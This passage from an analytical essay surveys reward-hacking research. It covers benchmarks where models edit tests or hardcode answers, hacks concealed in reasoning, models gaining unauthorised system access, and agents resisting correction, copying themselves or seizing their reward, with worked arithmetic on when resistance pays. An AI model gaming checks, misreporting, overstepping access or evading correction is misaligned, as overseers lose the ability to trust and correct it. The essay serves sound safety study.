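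In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by altering tests to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic multi-file tasks, but on only 2.9% of a set of short single-file ones. However, the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

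Only some of this cheating is reward tampering. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which is tampering because it interferes with the process that computes the score. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, which exploits the proxy without altering it.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

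Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent clearly cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent that tried to build a database and ended up with parts that don't fit together would also have a gap. Part of the trend may therefore show only that stronger models are better programmers.

The gap also grew with the length of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. It never exceeded 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 on some over 25,000 lines, where the agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap. People give more capable agents longer tasks, so the gap could grow in practice even if it shrinks on any fixed task.

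### Ability or training?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counted how often 13 models took shortcuts on tasks that they could also have done honestly, such as copying answers from a file left next to the data. Success meant passing hidden checks, and Thaman identified shortcuts from logs of what each model had done. The hard versions of the tasks needed more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. Five of the models show the pattern:

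| Model | Success rate | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally good at the tasks, so ability alone can't explain the difference. The two DeepSeek models share their design and pretraining, but V3 was then trained mainly to imitate examples, while R1-Zero was trained only with RL. Comparing them suggests that RL increases hacking. So do the o3 checkpoints in the previous section, which sided more with the grader as training went on. But the DeepSeek models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

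All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard tasks, a clear overall pattern even though the increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to mean much by itself. This makes falling rates harder to interpret. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant trend over time across models from several developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that newer models may have moved their hacking to harder problems than the benchmark contains.

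Measurements from 2026 are also mixed. In June, Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, reported that newer models hacked far more than older ones, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Under stricter conditions, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91% to 82%. Cursor found that its own model was among those that hacked the most, which makes the study somewhat more credible than a vendor's report on its rivals.

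The same month, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

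Three months later, OpenAI reported a large improvement in its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for users, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a smaller improvement. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the model's system card (the safety report released with it), the model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6.

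Hacking rates therefore don't rise steadily with capability, and a developer can lower them a great deal from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the evidence on rates as mixed but reports that the hacks have clearly become more sophisticated. An early RL agent drove a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

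### Instructions and barriers

How often a model cheats can depend heavily on its instructions. In one of the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. The strict prompt helped much less on the harder multi-file tasks, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a way to hand the task back to a person reduced GPT-5's rate on those tasks further, to 9%.

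Other prompts have failed or backfired. Rogero reproduces a 2025 table from METR in which a model hacked a task 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate, and when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports that counting only suspiciously high scores missed many cases, because reading every run of o3 on the affected tasks turned up many more attempts that had failed.

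Making shortcuts harder to use is more dependable. Thaman restricted access to files and checked each step more strictly, which cut the average rate of shortcut use from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no loss of successful work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in increasingly obscure places on a computer. Two of the five models used the solution every time it was in plain view and never when it was hidden. The other three found it less often as the hiding places became more obscure. These results don't show how long such barriers would hold against better models, which may get past them.

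### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that learned to cheat on tests in the company's own RL environments for coding. Rogero reports that learning to cheat greatly increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

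The finding matters because nobody rewarded the sabotage. It also suggests that a poor proxy can do more damage than its errors would imply. For example, a few badly written coding tests could change how a model behaves towards its supervisors.

Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable limited the spread. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that a successful cheat strengthens a tendency to break rules when the prompt forbids cheating, but is consistent with following instructions when the prompt allows it. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works, and that the Anthropic team recommends it only alongside other protections.

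An attempt to reproduce the result outside Anthropic only partly succeeded. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute used other training environments and found that misbehaviour was rare on all but one of their tests. A reader noticed that the prompt asking for hacks produced the most misbehaviour on average, apparently the reverse of Anthropic's result. The researchers agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much about inoculation prompts.

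Models don't automatically learn to hack either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an RL experiment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. When EleutherAI instead trained models on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized the hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen models did. How far hacking spreads seems to depend on the model as well as the reward.

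### Systems that people can still correct

In all these experiments, people could stop the agent, inspect its work and train a replacement. The falling rates in some model families therefore depend on the developers as well as the models, because developers noticed a fault, changed the training and measured again. If an agent prevented its developers from doing this, the process that made its predecessors safer would not make it safer.

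Correction can also fail while people are still in charge. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first passing messages through it and later gaining administrator access. The company noticed only after more than two months, when the system crashed in July 2026. It revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests rather than to gain lasting power. People did regain control.

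Good results are hard to interpret for the same reason. METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour a reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect something worse. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. Google saw something similar on a small scale. After an accidental penalty on its written reasoning, a model mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

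Predicting takeover attempts from cheating takes more extrapolation than predicting results on one benchmark from results on another. A model usually loses nothing when it tries to cheat and fails, so even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. In the example from Dewey's argument, an agent that people would switch off after a failed takeover needs a 95% chance of success before an attempt is worthwhile. Frequent cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model would attempt a takeover. The absence of takeover attempts is also weak evidence that a model never would, because no model in these experiments had anything like a 95% chance of success. Gao and colleagues similarly warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do.

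## Could designers make the reward function track human values closely enough?

Developers have already made some models cheat much less by finding faults and retraining them. Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models seem far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that continues, a reward function might be good enough without ever matching human values exactly, because developers would catch each serious error before it did much harm. Marklund and colleagues' information bound doesn't rule this out, since it applies to a proxy that designers fix in advance.

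The reward could come from a person who is pleased with the work, a model of people's judgements, a network that combines measurements to suit each user, or a language model that grades by written principles.

### A reward button

In the simplest scheme, the designers connect the reward to a button on the wall, and the agent's owner presses it when pleased. The scheme needs no formula for human values. Hutter had something close to this in mind when he expected people to dictate what is good and bad.

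Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks the scheme would eventually end in disaster, but he also gives one of the best defences of it. In the comments on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he writes that the button, by definition, rewards exactly what the person wants until the agent can take the button. People might press it too early, for a plan that sounds good and flatters them, but Byrnes answers that they can wait. Someone who asks an agent to make a billion dollars can check the bank account, look into how the agent got the money, and press the button only when they are sure they won't regret it. If they do regret it, an "undo" option could reverse whatever the agent learned from that press. They don't have to understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

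Waiting makes rewards rare, so the agent has to learn from very little feedback. Current methods are bad at this, but Byrnes expects any agent with general intelligence to be good at it.

The trouble is that the agent learns to want the button press itself. *Reward button alignment*, which sets out the idea at more length, compares the button to an addictive drug. After a few doses, the agent wants more and works for whoever controls the supply. It may work very well, but like Dewey's agent, it does the job only to get the button pressed. Once it could seize the button, or threaten the person who presses it, the quality of that person's judgement would no longer matter. Byrnes suggests that developers could delay this by issuing the reward as cryptographic tokens from a guarded underground bunker with no network connection. The bunker would lower the agent's chance of taking control of the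 reward, but wouldn't change what it wants.

The button also fails where people can't tell good work from bad, even after waiting. Byrnes's main example is research on how to make AI safe. An agent that wants the button pressed would produce whatever convinces its owner, and specialists in this field have disagreed for so long that many of them must have been convinced by bad arguments. A commenter replied that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, which is why experienced researchers can have good taste in problems they haven't solved. Each is right about some kinds of work. The first heavy rain will show that an umbrella leaks, but a flaw in an argument that a powerful agent is safe might not show until somebody relies on it.

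### Judges that improve along with the agent

Having a person press a reward button for every piece of work is slow, and the same commenter argued that keeping people in the loop destroys most of the value of automation in complex fields. The alternative is to let a reward model assign the rewards.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out this programme in 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Where judging is hard, agents that have already been trained can help. Someone training an agent to write fantasy novels can't read thousands of drafts, but other agents could help them judge the drafts by summarising the plots, checking the grammar and commenting on how the characters develop. Once trained, the novel-writing agent could in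 turn help people judge something harder.

RLHF made the first half of the programme standard practice, and language models have since taken over much of the judging. Google DeepMind's alignment team uses such models and calls them autoraters. In one environment in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a model has to speed up an algorithm, and a script that it can't edit times the result. An autorater then reads what the model did and decides whether it cheated.

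The best argument for this approach is that the judge improves too, as Gao and colleagues' reward models did with more parameters and data. A judge can also have advantages that the agent lacks, such as more time, hidden tests, or a full log of the agent's actions. If designers build each new agent's judge from the best models available, the judge could keep up with the agent.

How good it has to be depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an agent can either do a job honestly or fake it, with the same effort, and the judge rewards all honest successes. Faking pays when

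$$1 - c > s$$

where *c* is the share of fakes that the judge catches and *s* is the agent's chance of succeeding honestly. If the agent can do the job 60% of the time, the judge only has to catch more than 40% of the fakes. If it can do the job 5% of the time, the judge has to catch more than 95%. A judge that keeps an agent honest on routine work may therefore corrupt it on exactly the problems that people most want solved. This fits Thaman's result that all 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder versions of their tasks.

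Better judges help only if they get better at judging hard problems at least as fast as agents get better at faking solutions. A chain of helpers can make this harder, because each one passes on its mistakes. If five helpers are each right 98% of the time, and a mistake by any of them misleads the person at the end, that person is right only about 90% of the time. Leike and colleagues' scheme would work best where people can check the final result independently of the helpers, for example by running a program or building a small model of a bridge.

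### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from the consequences of an agent's actions, but a single measurement would not make a useful assistant, because different users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number.

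If a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use their exam results. Users also report how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network so that it chooses better signals and can correct its mistakes. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. The upper level optimises the user's satisfaction, and the lower level optimises the measured signals.

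The scheme avoids the button's main weakness. A wearable tracker can supply thousands of measurements a day, while the user gives a rating perhaps once a week, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning. Because the agent is rewarded for results, it could also discover a training programme that no coach would have approved.

In an invented version of the fitness example, the agent gets one point for every 10,000 steps a day, one for every 8 hours of sleep, and one for every 20 beats per minute by which the user's resting heart rate is below 80. Good coaching would bring the user to 8,000 steps, 8 hours and 68 beats, for a score of 0.8 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.4. Byrnes suggests other ways to raise such a score, including attaching the tracker to a paint shaker and drugging the user to sleep. Giving the user a drug that slows the heart would also raise it.

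| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | All three count equally | Steps no longer count | Only heart rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.2 | **4.95** | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Sedatives | 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.35 | **2.25** | 0.5 |
| Drug that slows the heart | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.55 | 2.15 | **1.4** |

At first, the paint shaker scores highest. The user complains, the network stops counting steps, and sedatives score highest. After another complaint, the network counts only heart rate, and the heart drug scores highest. No set of positive weights on the three signals makes coaching the highest-scoring plan.

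Byrnes's central objection is that if every setting of a reward function leads a capable agent to do something dangerous, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses between settings. His example, which he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", is a reward with a hundred adjustable weights, on everything from the user's body mass index to a company's profits, and two big buttons marked "good" and "bad" that tune them.

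But a neural network can do more than weigh signals. Suppose it learns that nobody benefits from more than 10,000 steps, more than 8 hours of sleep or a heart rate below 60, and gives no extra reward beyond those points. The paint shaker then earns 1.95, the sedatives 1.6 and the heart drug 2.15, so coaching earns the most, with 2.4. Byrnes's examples therefore don't show that a sufficiently flexible network must fail. However, an agent able to combine plans could put the tracker on the shaker and give the user the heart drug, which earns 1 + 0.75 + 1, or 2.75. Each correction removes the best trick the designers know about, and the agent then uses the next best one.

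This example shows two different problems. The paint shaker tampers with the reward function's inputs, and more reliable sensors would help with that. They would not help with the sedatives, because the user really does sleep for 14 hours. The sedatives earn reward because the function describes fitness badly.

Rewarding the agent for the user's satisfaction is supposed to deal with both problems. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could be the agent's single overall reward, with the measured signals as a means to it. The agent would then have no reason to sedate a user who would object. Byrnes replies that it could get a higher reward by forcing the user to give good ratings, or by changing the user so that they give good ratings willingly, which brings back the problem with the button.

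The proposal also has gaps unrelated to hostile agents. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a fairly sympathetic essay from August 2026, asks which signal should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should change the meaning of earlier signals. A user who sleeps less because they get up early to run has a good day by one measure and a bad one by another, and saying that the reward will adapt doesn't settle which measure should take priority.

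Silver and Sutton call their scheme a sketch. Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, because people can be both very capable and kind, and something in the brain's reward system must help to make them so. But he objects that nobody has written such a function down, and he asks Silver to publish one in enough detail for others to criticize it. Until somebody does, it is hard to say how much the flexibility of a neural network would help the reward function track human values.

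### Paperclips, and corrections that come too late

Silver answered a version of this objection on a Google DeepMind podcast. In one thought experiment, people ask a system to make as many paperclips as possible and it covers the world with them. Silver said that a system that aimed overall to support human well-being and understood people's signals of distress and happiness would adapt its mix of rewards "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips". He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

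A reward that designers can revise improves on one they fix in advance. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces the danger of a fixed reward with King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold. If Midas could revise his wish, he would do so when his first meal turned to gold, and he would have lost only a breakfast. But if he touched his daughter before the food, the revision would come too late to prevent a much greater loss.

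Learning preferences continuously also helps mainly with harm that people can undo. The total damage is then roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days until somebody corrects the agent. If an error does 1 unit of damage a day and users give feedback weekly, the total is about 7 units. An agent that works a hundred times faster would do about 700 units in the same week, so the feedback has to get faster as the agent does. Faster feedback doesn't help with irreversible harm unless it comes before the act.

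The agent may also favor or oppose being corrected, and which it does depends heavily on the details of its design. Suppose a paperclip agent will run for 100 days and can make 100 paperclips a day. It knows that after 10 days people will become distressed and change its reward so that it makes only 20.

If the agent judges every future by its present reward function, which gives one point per paperclip, accepting the change is worth 10 × 100 + 90 × 20, or 2,800 points. Suppose it could instead spend its first five days making sure that nobody can change its reward. If it succeeds, it makes 9,500 paperclips, and if it fails, people switch it off with none. It will try when

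$$9{,}500\,p > 2{,}800, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.29$$

Now suppose the agent adds up whatever reward it will actually receive, and the corrected function gives 5 points for each of the 20 paperclips. If it accepts the change, it earns 100 points a day throughout, or 10,000 in total, so it has no reason to resist. Silver seems to have this arrangement in mind. But the agent's reward now depends on signs of human distress and contentment, so it gains from anything that changes those signs. It could make fewer paperclips, or it could stop people from expressing distress.

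Weak agents can earn reward much more easily by honest means, and developers already correct them by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for quite a while. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers' intervention as another possible obstacle. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that expects its programmers to intervene could prepare in a similar way. It might behave perfectly while copying itself to machines the programmers don't control.

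An agent that tries the paint shaker gets a complaint and lowers its estimate of that plan's value. Learning from mistakes doesn't help if the agent successfully copies itself elsewhere or rewrites its reward function. The agent may also get a bad score at first, but by then nobody can act on that score.

Designers could give the agent a shorter-term goal, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as one of the main attractions of their agents.

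### Graders that know what people value

Byrnes's challenge to write down a reward function for human well-being was harder to meet when reward functions had to be formulas. Much of his essay assumes that they do, and he reminds readers that programmers write them in source code, not natural language. But that code can now send a log of the agent's actions to a language model and have it predict whether the user would approve. Any current language model can detect that a man who wanted to improve his fitness didn't mean for a machine to lock him in a gym.

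Anthropic's constitutional AI method, from 2022, was an early form of this. A language model compares two answers according to a written principle, such as preferring the less harmful one, and developers train the reward model on its choices. They can change a principle by rewriting a sentence, without collecting thousands of new human judgements.

This proposal also avoids Muehlhauser's objection to Hibbard, that a machine can understand human values without being motivated to serve them. Here the grader understands human values, and the agent only has to be motivated to get good grades. If the grades were accurate, the agent would have to serve those values to get good ones.

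Byrnes argues in a footnote that a second learning system inside the reward function may change how an agent games the reward, but not whether it can. He is right that the grader remains a proxy. It judges evidence the agent helped produce, and it can make mistakes about inputs unlike any it has seen. Some of these mistakes would be harmless. Byrnes mentions that a language model trained too hard against a reward model, without a drift penalty, may end up printing one word over and over for a high score. But he doesn't address how much harder a good grader makes it to game the reward. The paint shaker beats a step counter with no effort, whereas the agent has to falsify the logs or hide its purpose to beat a grader that reads the logs. Grading of this kind should remove nearly all the crude failures, and those that remain will tend to look acceptable to the grader.

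Google came across a small example by accident. In October 2026 Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google's full safety report gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

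| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms to do with hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how much the model wrote about hacking would have thought the penalty was working very well.

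In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the model's reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning, rather than training for longer, caused the fall in such mentions. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which leaves that reasoning more useful to people who want to know what a model is doing.

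Training made the model less likely to write the words that brought a penalty, while the hacks themselves often went unpenalized. The model need not have planned this, though a more capable one could presumably do it on purpose. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

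The example is stronger evidence against using graders carelessly than against using them at all. A penalty that applied only to the shortcuts, and caught most of them, would have made hacking less common. But developers can only penalise the hacks they detect, and the results don't show the ones they miss.

### Today's models as evidence

Language models mostly behave well, but this may be due more to imitation than to reward. According to *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, most of Gemini's safety properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from RL. If the same is true of other models, their good behaviour mainly shows that imitating decent people works. That is encouraging for anyone who builds agents this way, but it is little evidence about whether a reward function could track human values closely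 enough without imitation.

Byrnes likewise traces the niceness of today's chatbots to imitation, and accepts that it is largely real. In 2025 he saw small but increasing amounts of what he calls sociopathic behaviour, which he blamed on RL. But he expected the big AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon, without any new ideas, because developers can penalise flagrant lying and cheating just as they can reward correct answers. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, from July 2026, he still mostly excluded language models from his argument.

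The recent falls in cheating therefore fit both Byrnes's predictions and the optimists'. They are real progress, but they don't show which view is right, because the disagreement is about agents able to get around their developers. Byrnes even worries that the debugging loop will suppress the warning signs of something worse, and that developers will congratulate themselves and carry on. An agent that clearly could seize its reward and chose not to would be evidence for the optimists, and Byrnes agrees that it would be a reason for hope.

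A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that developers may be unable to build extremely capable agents until they learn to specify rewards properly, and by then they would know how to specify safe ones. Goodhart's law applies to ability as well as to safety, so an agent that games its reward will write papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes tests but doesn't work. Byrnes answered that customers can usually tell in the end whether a product works, so developers can reward real results and make a lot of money from an agent that would turn on them if it could. His answer is convincing for products with clear results but weaker for long research projects. In those projects, poorly specified rewards may well hold developers back, though this would delay dangerous agents without making them safe.

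### Sutton's response

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and he has responded more broadly to fears about AI in his talks. In one that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether the threat is a property of AI systems, which "don't even exist yet", or something that people project onto a stranger. Byrnes answers that Sutton and Silver predict the abilities of future agents in their paper by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, and that people can reason about the agents' motives in the same way.

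Sutton also questions whether AI systems need to share human values. At a 2023 event in Toronto that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. People with different goals find common ground, and he thought AI systems could too.

If Sutton is right, the reward doesn't have to track human values closely, because agents and people can bargain over their disagreements. Bargaining works best when each side has something that the other needs and can't take by force. Byrnes uses the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have profited from trade with the people already living there but often found it more profitable to kill or enslave them. He adds that working adults could also take belongings from their pets and elderly parents, but don't because they like having them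 around. Sutton's hope is reasonable for agents of about human ability in a world where many others can restrain them. If an ultraintelligent agent didn't need people, common ground would depend on what the agent cared about, which depends on how its designers trained it.

### How close is close enough?

The answer changes with the agent, because a more capable agent considers more plans and so has more chances to find one that the reward function gets badly wrong. Suppose that one plan in a million is a disaster that the reward function scores above every sound plan, and that such errors are scattered at random among the plans that the agent considers. The chance that an agent comparing *n* plans finds at least one of them, and so chooses it, is

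$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{n}$$

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A reward function that is quite safe for the first agent is far too risky for the last. To bring the last agent's risk down to 1%, designers would have to reduce the errors to about one plan in a billion. Real errors don't fall at random. They may lie far from any plan that a sensible agent would consider, which would make these figures too pessimistic. But training may instead lead the agent to them, as it did with the shortcuts that Google's model stopped mentioning.

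Some errors also matter more than others. A reward function that slightly overvalues Spanish grammar will produce a dull tutor. The most serious errors are about irreversible actions, especially those that stop people from correcting other errors. Many alignment researchers hope that if agents reliably checked with people before doing anything irreversible, a rough idea of human values would be enough for everything else, because people could correct it along the way. The reward function would then need to closely track only human judgements about when to stop and ask, a much smaller set than all human values.

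That smaller requirement is easier to state than to turn into a reward. If an agent gets a point each time it asks permission, it can collect points by asking about trivial things. If it gets a point each time the user approves, it does better by describing its plans in whatever way gets approval. If it loses points for irreversible actions, it has a reason to hide them. Dewey suggested building value learners instead, agents that treat human values as something to find out rather than a signal to collect.

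## Which designs would avoid the argument, and what would they give up?

Dewey's argument applies to an agent that searches as widely as it can for ways to increase the reward it observes. Designers could give the agent a different goal, or they could limit how hard or how far ahead it optimises. Either change would sacrifice something, often one of the abilities that made a powerful agent attractive.

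### Goals other than reward

Dewey's first alternative was the observation-utility maximiser. It makes the same calculation as AI-RL, but a utility function *U* that the designers supply takes the place of the sum of rewards:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{f} P(f \mid h, a_k)\,U(h, a_k, f)$$

*U* scores a whole history of actions and observations. If a river-cleaning robot swaps its water sensor for a fake one, the history includes the swap, and *U* can give it a low score even if the readings show clean water. As Dewey told Welch, an agent that maximizes *U* also has no reason to rewrite *U*, because it would judge the result by its present *U*. The design therefore removes Dewey's premise that the agent's final goal is the reward it observes. According to *Embedded Agency*, an advanced RL agent keeps working against every measure to stop it wireheading, whereas this design eliminates the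 problem.

But designers have to write *U* themselves, a job that RL was supposed to spare them. Everitt and Hutter call this the main drawback of such agents. If *U* leaves out something people care about, the agent will sacrifice it, just as it would with a bad reward function.

Dewey's value learner starts with many candidate utility functions and a rule for how evidence changes their probabilities:

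$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{f} P(f \mid h, a_k) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h, a_k, f)\,U(h, a_k, f)$$

The essay *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich but doesn't know whether they are at home or at work. Suppose it thinks the two equally likely, a correct delivery earns it 1 point, and finding out where the person is loses it 0.1 points. If the drone judged the future by its present probabilities, a delivery to either place would always be worth 0.5 points, so it would have no reason to find out. A value learner uses the probabilities it will have at the end. It expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points from finding out and 0.5 from guessing, so it finds out.

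Although the drone's goal can change, the drone can't expect to steer it towards something easier. If home is nearer, the drone could send itself a message that the person is at home. But the probabilities depend on the whole history, including the fact that the drone wrote the message, so the message isn't evidence. Honest investigation doesn't raise the probability of "home" on average either, because checking might raise it from 50% to 100% but is equally likely to lower it to 0%.

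The formula requires the agent to consider every possible future, which no computer can do. A value learner that instead looks only a few steps ahead could sabotage its own later planning. In the comments, the essay's author compares such an agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just afterwards. Two years later he will care about repaying it, which would spoil the plan, so he has a reason to stop his later self from worrying.

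### Utility from the agent's own model

Hibbard proposed that the agent should learn a model of the world and then calculate utility from the model instead of from its observations. For example, he cares about his dogs, which are out of sight, and believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television changes what he sees without changing this belief. Likewise, if a robot warmed its temperature sensor with a cup, its model would contain both the cup and the freezing room, so it would still score the room as freezing.

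He tested the idea in a small world with three yes-or-no variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, as with the delusion box, but it doesn't, because it would lose track of the cycle. Its guess would be right 99% of the time after one step without real observations, but only about 66% of the time after a hundred.

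Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown this only by example and not proved it for a broad class of agents. In a perfectly predictable world, the agent would have no reason to keep looking once it had learned the cycle. The larger difficulty is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the program can find John Smith and his health in a model that nobody designed. In a neural network, these may be patterns spread over a huge set of numbers.

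Everitt and colleagues point out that if the program misreads some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can score well by adopting those beliefs. They also show that an agent of this kind may have an incentive to protect its current model from change, because a new model could alter what its goal refers to. Hibbard's design removes the same premise as Dewey's, but it can give the agent a reason to resist learning.

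### Judging the future by today's reward function

Designers can also keep an ordinary reward function and have the agent evaluate every simulated future with the current version of that function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

In their grid of rocks and diamonds, suppose the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent walks past the user. An agent that uses its current reward function leaves alone the tiles that set the rewards, but its response to the user depends on how it plans. If it considers that a corrected version of itself would remove the rocks, it avoids the user. The paperclip agent in the previous section protected its reward for the same reason.

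The other option is to have the agent plan as if it would follow its current reward function forever, even though it won't. Such an agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. Dewey's argument assumes that the agent loses something when people correct it, and this agent leaves that loss out of its calculations. But the agent also doesn't prepare for changes to its reward function, so it might push the only diamond into a corner where nobody can get it out, shortly before the user asks for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore see a choice between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it.

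Their result also assumes that nobody but the agent can read its reward function. If other agents could, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate. The method also leaves the function's inputs unprotected, so designers would have to combine it with a method like Hibbard's.

In another variant, the agent pursues the reward function that the user *would have* chosen if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the real user. But it has to work out what would have happened, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

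### Agents that are unsure what people want

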